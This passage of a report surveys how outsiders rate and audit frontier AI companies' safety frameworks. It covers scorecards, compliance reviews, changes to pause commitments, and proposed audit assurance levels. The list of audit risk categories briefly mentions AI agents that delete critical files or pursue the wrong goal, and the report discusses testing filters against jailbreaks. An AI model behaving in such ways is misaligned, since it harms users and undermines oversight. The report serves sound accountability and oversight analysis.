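| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty, for example with safety margins and backup measures? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? |
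| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people responsible have the resources and independence they need? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do outside experts review the framework and audit how the company applies it? |

These questions are closer to what a worried reader wants to know. A framework can be complete and still set all its thresholds too high, which the credibility criterion should catch. But graders would need expertise and could easily disagree, especially in the middle of the scale. Stelling and colleagues object that words like "robustness" don't specify which practices would satisfy them. Alaga and colleagues similarly concede that a company can learn from their rubric what to improve, but not how.

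The rubric can be applied in three ways. One is a survey of independent experts, ideally more than 20. Another is a Delphi study, in which experts grade the frameworks, discuss their reasons in a workshop and may then change their grades. The third is an audit with access to confidential information and staff. Alaga and colleagues think an audit would be particularly useful for judging credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which implies that these four of the seven criteria are hard to judge from public documents. They graded only imaginary frameworks, to show how the rubric would be used.

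They also advise against a single overall grade. A framework with an F on both effectiveness criteria and an A on everything else would not deserve praise, but its average would make it look respectable. For graders who want one number anyway, they suggest multiplying the scores for the three groups of criteria, which are effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Suppose one framework scores 0.5 on all three, while another scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0. Both average 0.5, but multiplying gives the first 0.125 and the second 0, because outsiders could not confirm the second framework's effectiveness or adherence.

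The suggested formula also gives each group a weight, but as written the weights multiply every company's result by the same constant, so they don't affect the ranking. To make one group count for more, a rater would have to use the weights as exponents.

### Grades from a panel

The July edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains, using public material and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute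 averaged the experts' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get each company's overall grade.

Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. In the Governance and Accountability domain, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

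The letter grades exaggerate the differences between the scores. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the summary table but a C+ in the text. A C+ is worth 2.3, so if the institute rounds down, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. Anthropic received a C+ and was 0.04 short of a B-.

"Governance" also means something different in the index. Three of the four indicators in the domain concern whistleblowing: how much of its policy a company publishes, how good the policy is, and whether staff can speak up safely in practice. The fourth concerns the company's legal structure and mandate. In the SaferAI rating, by contrast, a culture of speaking up is one of three culture criteria and counts for about 3% of the governance score. The index covers risk officers, committees and audits, which bear on whether anyone can stop a launch, in a separate domain called Safety Frameworks.

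The reviewers' comments are often more useful than the grades, because a company can act on them and a later reader can check whether it did. The reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. They found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, and that even the best policies contained little about how the company would investigate a report or check that the system works.

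Reviewers had more trouble when evidence was lacking. Some found little to grade at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the absence of any reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reports could mean that staff are content or too frightened to talk.

The five companies that answered the survey also took the top five places. Perhaps more responsible companies are more willing to answer, but answering also lets a company fill gaps in its public record, and taking part is itself an indicator under Information Sharing. Z.ai answered the survey and finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

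The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the Hugging Face break-in in July or how OpenAI responded.

### How much there is to read

All these ratings depend on what companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure itself. It is the third edition of a project that scores developers on how open they are about their work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products run on. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

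Developers tend to publish the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but often without enough information for an outsider to judge them. They reveal much less about their methods, what part outsiders played and whether anyone else could reproduce the results. They also disclose little about how much of the test material was already in the training data, the problem that made OpenAI distrust Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

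The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* speculates that this is because large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from being very open. If so, pressure from scorecards may move companies out of the lowest ranks without bringing any of them near the top.

The average may have fallen by 18 points because companies disclosed less, or because raters added companies that were more secretive or asked harder questions.

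### Is Meta ahead of Google DeepMind?

The ratings agree about some companies and differ sharply about others. SaferAI rates Meta's framework at 21% and Google DeepMind's at 20%. Stelling and colleagues note that AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute also scores Google DeepMind well above Meta, by 2.01 to 1.32. The Cambridge reviewers did the same in 2023, by 75% to 48%.

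| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Stelling and colleagues, governance | Future of Life Institute, overall | Future of Life Institute, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 2.01 | C- |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 1.32 | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0.65 | F |

Meta's lead over Google DeepMind in the SaferAI rating is too small to mean much. One criterion, whether a company publishes a model of how each risk could lead to harm, carries 4% of the total weight. Google DeepMind scored 25% on it and Meta scored 50%. If the graders had placed Google DeepMind one step higher, at 50%, its total would have risen by one point and eliminated Meta's lead.

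The large gaps elsewhere come mostly from what the raters read. SaferAI's first rating, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. For this one, the team read only the frameworks, partly to avoid favouring large companies that publish a great deal. Meta's framework is unusually specific about how an attack might unfold, and it scores 41% for risk modelling against Google DeepMind's 13%. Meta's also describes how the company would look for new dangers after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

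The other scorecards also count safety research, testing and documentation, and they rank the developers in a different order. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment and a B- for information sharing, and gave Meta a D+ for both.

The index's Safety Frameworks domain allows a rough test of this explanation, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence but left the grading to its own panel. If the difference in subject matter were the main cause, the gap should shrink in this domain, and it does, with Google DeepMind getting a C and Meta a C-. Some of the remaining gap may be a difference in judgement, and some may come from changes to the frameworks, which both companies had updated by the time the panel graded them.

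On governance, both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but they disagree about the companies below them. SaferAI's order is xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, and the institute's is the reverse. Whistleblowing accounts for part of this difference. Each team was right about what it read, but they read different documents. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for a culture of speaking up, because xAI promises in its framework to protect people who report breaches. OpenAI got only 25%, because it mentions a whistleblowing policy in its framework without promising that there will be no retaliation. The institute's panel looked beyond the frameworks, and OpenAI has published a whistleblowing policy while xAI has not.

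For the same reason, averaging the scorecards would not produce a better one. SaferAI's rating is more useful for finding out what Meta has committed itself to, while the index is more useful for judging how much safety work outsiders can see at a company. When two ratings conflict, the quotations behind the scores usually show why.

Agreement between them is also weaker evidence than it seems. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and took some of its evidence on safety research from AI Lab Watch, and Stein-Perlman was one of the Cambridge reviewers. These groups all rate Anthropic highly, which is some evidence about Anthropic, but less than if they had worked independently.

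### The case against scoring documents

Because Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promised rather than what they did, a company with strong controls and a thin document will score too low, and one that breaks its promises will score too high. The team replies that its criteria cover things a company ought to publish, so a low score means that the framework as written describes inadequate risk management. That reply works if the aim is accountability, since outsiders can't hold a company to rules they have never seen, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the company behaves.

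Readers can easily mistake a rating of a company's documents for a rating of its practice. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that a score of 100% in one edition of the SaferAI rating meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way, but the graders had not observed any implementation. SaferAI's own scale makes this mistake more likely, because its definitions of several levels refer to "implementation".

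Some statements in a framework deserve more trust than others. Readers can believe OpenAI's statement that its leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, because the admission does not flatter the company. A promise of independent review is easier to make and needs more checking. A missing promise is harder to interpret, because detailed commitments can expose a company to legal liability, so its lawyers may leave out something that staff do every day.

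The Future of Life Institute tries to assess what companies actually do by using survey answers, press reports and each company's record with whistleblowers. For example, its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. But the institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true.

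Another complaint is that graders give credit for having a rule, however bad it is. A company can earn marks for defining a capability threshold that is too high to catch anything, or for hiring an auditor who lacks the expertise to find a problem. Amazon has the highest score for measures to protect its models from theft, 74%, largely because its framework spends nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses. That detail is better than a vague assurance, but it doesn't show whether the measures would stop a determined thief. Stelling and colleagues say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on how well the measures perform. Their checklist is still useful as a first pass, because a company has to write down a threshold before anyone can evaluate it.

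Grading also involves judgement, which the two main ratings handle differently. Anyone can look up why SaferAI gave a company 25% and argue for 50%, but only one person set each initial score, so there is no second independent score to compare it with. The Future of Life Institute has several people grade most domains, which should reduce the effect of any one grader's quirks. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell a C that everyone agreed on from a C that averages an A and an F. Alaga and colleagues suggested that raters publish the spread of grades along with the reasons, which would take little work and show readers which differences to ignore.

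The raters have views and connections of their own. The team discloses in a footnote that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which then came third overall and second on governance. As a partial check, we can recalculate the governance results without G42. The peer ceiling falls from 75% to about 70%, mainly because no other company scores above 25% for a management risk committee, and the median falls from 20% to 18%. The gap between them shrinks from 55 points to about 52, so the finding about the industry doesn't depend on G42. We can't tell from this whether G42's own rank is fair. People who helped write a document may see its merits more easily, and SaferAI's advice would naturally follow the criteria it believes in.

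The Future of Life Institute's outlook affects its choice of indicators. One of the ten indicators under Information Sharing is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Another domain takes military work into account. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the panel's criticism of defence contracts is not evidence that military use alone makes a model unsafe. A reader who disagrees with the institute on these questions can ignore the overall grade and still use the evidence on audits or whistleblowing.

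*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* also has a connection to an AI developer, as one contributor, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the index, the scores were final by then and he had no further part in the project.

Finally, companies can write their policies to score well. SaferAI makes this fairly easy, because it publishes a suggested improvement for every criterion. A policy writer could follow these suggestions by adding a committee or an annual review, and the score would rise even if the committee had not yet met. Stelling and colleagues recognise that public ratings may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation.

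Supporters of ratings think the same pressure can do some good. Alaga and colleagues hope that companies will compete to look responsible and improve their frameworks as a result. Even a promise made for show gives employees, journalists and regulators something definite to ask about. So far there is little sign that companies are trying hard to please the graders. If they were, the median score would be higher than 18%, since a company could earn some of the missing marks by adding a paragraph. If investors and regulators give these scores more weight, companies will have more reason to add that paragraph, and readers will not be able to tell from the framework whether anyone has acted on it.

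## How can outsiders tell whether a company follows its own policy?

The most direct way to check whether a company follows its safety framework is a compliance review, in which an outside party compares what the company promised with what its staff did. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains how to conduct one. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews, but there seemed to be no practical guidance.

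A compliance review does not assess whether the framework is strict enough. A company with lax rules could therefore pass while one with safer models fails because its rules are more demanding.

### How a compliance review works

The company first chooses a reviewer. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience of compliance work and keeping clients' secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but they have limited capacity and had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues favour a Big Four firm that brings in specialists, though it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake when several firms are involved. At least one co-author works for METR, which could gain work from this arrangement.

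The company then decides what the reviewer may see. The options are much the same as for internal audit, ranging from organisation charts and board minutes, through approval emails and internal reports, to system logs and the models themselves. The emails and reports can show whether the promised processes exist.

One way to judge compliance is for a reviewer to grade each promise as written, which takes little work but leaves a lot to interpretation. Another is for the company to turn its promises into controls that a reviewer can mark yes or no. For example, if it has promised to keep a model's safety case (the structured argument that the model is safe enough) accurate after release, the controls might include naming two people to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The reviewer then tests a random sample. Controls are much easier to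 check, but a reviewer could confirm that the meeting took place without learning whether the discussion was useful.

The third method grades the maturity of each process from one to five. If a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous thresholds, level one means it makes few forecasts or none, and level three means it makes them consistently and managers use them. Homewood and colleagues think this method probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

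After a review, the company can publish nothing, a detailed report, or something in between. If the findings are bad, it can carry on as normal, or it can delay training or release until it has fixed all the failures or only those in areas it chose beforehand. The company also decides when reviews happen. If it picks each date as it goes along, it can wait until its record looks good. If the date is fixed, staff may behave better only around that time. Tying reviews to model releases makes this useful, because staff are then most careful when the risk is highest, but the launch may have to wait for the reviewer.

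Homewood and colleagues combine these choices into three designs:

| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an evaluation firm | Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| Information | Organisation charts, board minutes and similar documents | Those, plus process documents and staff interviews | All of these, plus daily operations and technical material |
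| Method | Grade the framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| Publication | A statement that the review took place | The overall result; a summary goes privately to customers, industry bodies and governments | A public summary; the same groups get detailed results privately |
| Response to failures | No delays | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a broader set of key areas complies |
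| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

The public would learn almost nothing from a review that followed the minimalist design. An accounting firm with little knowledge of AI would read some high-level documents, and the company would announce that a review had happened, perhaps without giving the result. Homewood and colleagues consider both the minimalist and middle designs feasible for a first review, but of the two, only the middle one gives outsiders a result and has the reviewer talk to staff. Even in the comprehensive design, the company chooses its reviewer and decides which failures are serious enough to delay a launch.

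### What a review gains and what it costs

People tend to work more carefully when they expect an audit, and employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. The evidence for these benefits comes from other industries.

The clearest danger of an outside compliance review is a leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a flaw during a compliance review and later used it to access data from the bank Capital One. Companies can reduce this risk by vetting reviewers and logging which files they open. Reviews also take managers' and lawyers' time. Some of that expense is the same for a company of any size, so small developers may not be able to afford reviews.

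A reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to pass the client. Employees may withhold information, especially if they stand to gain from a launch or fear that talking would breach a confidentiality agreement. The company's lawyers may worry that a review will create a record of dangers the company knew about and ignored, which could be used against it in court. Private interviews and whistleblower protection should ease employees' fears, but they don't remove the company's legal reason to avoid a written record.

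### What would prove a breach?

More access does not help much if the promise is vague. Two provisions that Anthropic added or kept in 2026 show the difference a specific promise makes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, covers models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, the company says it "will maintain or improve on" its existing protections, including classifiers (automated filters that screen for dangerous content) at least as robust as its first generation.

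A reviewer could test whether a company has weakened its filters by running the same jailbreaks against the original filters and the current ones. If many more got through the current ones, that would be strong evidence of a breach. Logs showing that engineers had switched the filters off for ordinary customers would also be strong evidence. An outsider could find a jailbreak that works today, but could not show that the protection had got worse without access to the original filters. The reviewer and the company would also have to agree on which attacks to use, because a new filter may stop more attacks overall but miss one that the old filter caught.

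The other provision concerns pausing. According to its policy page, Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it deems this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it (Anthropic, 2026). The company cannot breach this provision by pausing or by declining to pause, so even a reviewer who read every company email could not find a breach. If every member of the safety staff asked for a pause and the chief executive refused, that might be a terrible decision, but it would not breach the provision.

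Anthropic presented this as a clarification, not a promise. However, Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing. These phrases sound like commitments but are just as hard to breach. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing them with if-then rules. For example, a company could promise that if two evaluations disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, it will consult outside experts before release and record their advice. Releasing the model without that record would then breach the policy.

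Companies have a reason to avoid precise rules, because outsiders can more easily tell when those are broken. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's law on frontier developers, argues that penalizing companies for breaching their own frameworks gives them more reason to write frameworks that are hard to breach.

### What outsiders have found from public evidence

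Outsiders without access can most easily notice a missing document. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, also called a system card. At Seoul the year before, xAI and the other signatories had agreed to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations (ITPro, *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*). Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. xAI published a card in August, after people had been using the model for weeks. The Seoul text set no deadline for such reports, so xAI could argue that it had kept its word.

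Signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. By METR's count, eight of the 20 had not done so by that December: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some of them may have published safety documents that METR did not count. Mistral, although it signed the commitment, has a more general objection to this kind of scrutiny. After the Future of Life Institute gave it a failing grade in July, it told Axios that such scorecards penalise open models, whose users can build in the controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

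Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked a wider set of promises. In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. The team split these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two people independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76% of them, and the team settled the rest by discussion. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

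Two of the paper's figures are inconsistent with its other results. It gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds, so the average cannot be higher than 5 × 66.7% ÷ 16, or about 21%, and 17% must be the right figure. The paper also lists Adobe at 36.7%, but the averages it reports are correct only if Adobe scored 50%.

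A zero in this study means the team found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had mostly not promised to publish any. A company could guard its weights very well and have good reason to say little about how. Some high scores are no more informative. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, many of them because they don't make models that produce either. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Wang and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the companies would have done the same things without signing.

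Critics can sometimes build a case by comparing two public documents. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog group the Midas Project, accuses OpenAI of evading its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, which the Midas Project says should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend. Settling the dispute would mean establishing what the framework requires and which safeguards OpenAI had in place. Internal records may be needed to confirm the safeguards.

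Outsiders learn of other lapses only because the company reports them. In reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. That may have been sensible, but the late round would have met the new deadline with nearly three months to spare.

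### When the company changes the rule

A company can avoid breaching its policy by loosening it first. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while they were being assessed by Stelling and colleagues, who could therefore compare the old and new versions.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Outside experts will test the safeguards by attacking them | No commitment to outside tests; xAI "may" show experts unredacted publications |
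| xAI, February to August 2025 | xAI will notify law enforcement immediately | xAI "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Staff will update safety cases after release | Staff "may" update them if monitoring shows a need |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Threshold for AI research: progress at, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | Progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates |
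| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Names three councils that review decisions | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They acknowledge that a company may simplify its public text while keeping or tightening its internal practice, and that some of the old promises may have been badly designed. But a reviewer who applied the new texts would have to accept conduct that the old ones prohibited.

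The timing of a policy change can also raise suspicion. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards, ASL-3, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. The original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy linked levels of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable.

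Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others continue with weaker ones, the least careful developers determine how fast AI advances. The developer that stopped can also no longer do safety research at the frontier, so the world could end up less safe. The company acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

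Anthropic's policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing the models would not make even state-backed groups much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard if other developers do not. Its own plan includes security research, logs of all critical development work and published Risk Reports with outside review. A compliance reviewer can check whether Anthropic produced the logs and reports, but the policy no longer requires the company to stop if its safeguards fall short.

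Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If so, people relied on assurances that went further than the policy's text.

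The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable, though he prefers an open retreat to a quiet one just before a release. In a second post, he adds that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. According to Axios, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and accused them of "moving the goalposts". Several of these reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI, but anyone can check their conclusion by comparing the old and new texts.

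The critics are right that outsiders have lost the most important commitment they could hold Anthropic to, though outsiders have gained some smaller checks in return. In April, for instance, the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. These changes should improve the evidence about Anthropic's risks, but they don't limit how much risk the company can take.

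### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept some stronger commitments for cases where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Other companies also refer to competitors, usually to decide how much danger a new model adds. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's policy allowed the company to justify a release by how little the model added to the risk from competitors' models. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely" enable an attack. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its contribution to the risk would then be small.

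Each of these decisions can look reasonable while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose every company may release a model that raises the existing risk by up to 10%. After ten releases at that limit, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though every company has followed the rules. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed threshold could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards.

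These clauses are also hard to review, because a reviewer working at one company cannot check whether another's safeguards are really weaker. Homewood and colleagues argue that published compliance reviews would help by giving companies better evidence about what their competitors do. That would work only if the reviews covered the actual safeguards and the companies published more than the fact that a review took place.

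### What change logs and notice periods would fix

A change log lists each revision to a policy and the reasons for it. Without one, readers of Google DeepMind's policy had to compare two long documents to discover that "will" had become "may". Reviewers also need a log because policies change quickly. For example, a reviewer covering Anthropic's conduct in the year to 8 July 2026 would have to apply six versions of its policy, each to the period when it was in force.

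The company writes its own log, however, and may play down a change. In April Anthropic said two edits did not significantly change the substance of its policy. One clarified how much AI must speed up AI research to cross a threshold. The new wording requires the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities to double, but some readers might have thought that doubling researchers' productivity was enough. Productivity could well double first, so to those readers the edit raised the threshold. Anthropic published a marked-up copy, which let them judge the exact changes for themselves.

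A notice period would prevent last-minute policy changes before a release. If Anthropic had needed to give 60 days' notice of its May 2025 revision, it would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the old security standard or wait. Employees and customers would also have had time to object. However, a company might be stuck with a bad rule for two months. It could let stricter rules take effect at once and delay only looser ones, but people would disagree about which rules were stricter, as they might over the April edit.

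Advance notice would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because the company could have announced the decision in December and made the same change in February. To prevent that, someone outside management would need the power to block the change. In the version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic's board had to approve changes and the company had to consult the trust. A reviewer could ask what the trust advised about dropping the promise and whether any board member voted against the change.

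## What changes when assessors are let inside?

Anthropic's records would show whether any director voted against dropping the promise to pause. Outsiders cannot read those records, but an assessor working inside the company might be able to, and could also question the people who were present. An assessor with that access can replace some guesses about a company's conduct with evidence. However, the company usually decides who comes in, what they see and what they may publish, so readers have to judge those terms as well as the findings.

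The most detailed proposal for this kind of work is the frontier AI audit that Brundage and colleagues described in January 2026. Auditors would apply outside standards as well as the company's own, so a company with a lax framework could pass a compliance review and still do badly in an audit. The proposal's 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain work if audits became common, though authors did not have to agree with every claim.

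### Why audit the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw conclusions about the company as a whole, because a true finding about one part of it can mislead people about the rest. They call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen.

A developer has many models in use at once, including research versions and staff tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors who examined only the models on sale could miss the riskiest ones. In July they would have missed the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Even if auditors pick the right model, engineers may later connect it to a new tool or relax a filter, which can make the findings out of date even though the model has not changed.

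Safe parts can also combine into something dangerous. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm once developers build it into an agent that works for hours and uses many tools. A company may protect its public service carefully but leave the model weights exposed, so that a thief could run the model without safeguards. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low.

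Auditors therefore need to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. If a company cannot account for its computing power, it may have trained a model the auditors don't know about. Auditors assess governance in its own right, but they also use what they learn about it to judge how far to believe everything else. For example, to weigh an internal safety report, an auditor needs to know who wrote it and what that person stood to lose from a bad result.

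The proposed audits cover four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks;
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent that deletes critical files or pursues the wrong goal;
- information security, including theft of model weights or customer data;
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. The only incidents outside the categories either did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very serious harm. The team left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills by relying on AI. It also found that company policies fully cover only one category, information security, and partly cover the other three. An auditor who checked a company only against its own policy would therefore overlook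 some harm that people have already reported.

### Four levels of assurance

An AI Assurance Level describes how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe the company is. Auditors could conclude at a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The levels differ in how long auditors stay, what they see and what they must take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

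| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they take on trust | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; a few key staff | Most of what the company tells them | Three weeks of testing produced no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack |
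| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the internals of key systems; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff in several departments | That the areas they did not sample resemble those they did, and that nobody is actively deceiving them | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure for this model |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size |
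| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, the hardware itself and unannounced inspections by separate teams | That nobody has a method of evasion unknown to the people who designed the checks | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat |

The imaginary company from earlier published a hacking score of 54% after a tester had measured 68%. AAL-1 auditors would run their own tests and might find the higher ability, but they would be unlikely to learn that the company already knew about it. AAL-2 auditors could find the unpublished result if they happened to sample the right logs, or if the tester mentioned it in an interview. AAL-3 auditors could follow the release decision as the company made it.

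In governance audits, AAL-2 is the first level that lets auditors compare rules with behaviour. Auditors at AAL-1 study an organisation chart and ask who reports to whom. At AAL-2, they also read release checklists and records of escalated warnings, then ask staff in different departments how a decision was really made. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they expected AAL-2 audits to become practical by mid-2026.

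The two highest levels depend on technology that does not yet work well enough. To rule out secret training runs, auditors would have to track a company's use of computing power and match it to known projects, which is technically difficult. AAL-3 would also require automatic monitoring of models and deployments over several years, and someone other than the audited company would have to pay.

AAL-4 auditors would have to assume that a company with large resources is trying to deceive them. They could not trust even the chips, and would destroy samples of the hardware to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare the confidence required at AAL-4 to what countries need when they verify arms control treaties. One building block, a secure environment in which the company and the auditor can each keep secrets from the other, has so far been tested only on small systems that were not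 in commercial use. The team guessed that AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

An audit result should also expire. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance and safety culture once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. For settings that change from day to day, they want automatic monitoring and a certificate that lapses when its assumptions no longer hold.

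### Reviews by invitation

Until the autumn of 2026, most outside reviewers with non-public information had much narrower jobs. In 2025, OpenAI asked METR to comment on its safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. This kind of assessment, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a "methodology review" (METR, 2025), is meant to improve how a company tests a model. OpenAI published a list of the METR recommendations it had adopted, with reasons.

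Such a reviewer answers only the questions the company asks. OpenAI did not ask METR whether gpt-oss would be dangerous in the hands of someone with more resources than OpenAI's threat model assumed. For example, a biology start-up that extensively retrained the model and then published the result would be out of scope. An earlier version of OpenAI's instructions also covered safeguards, but the final one did not.

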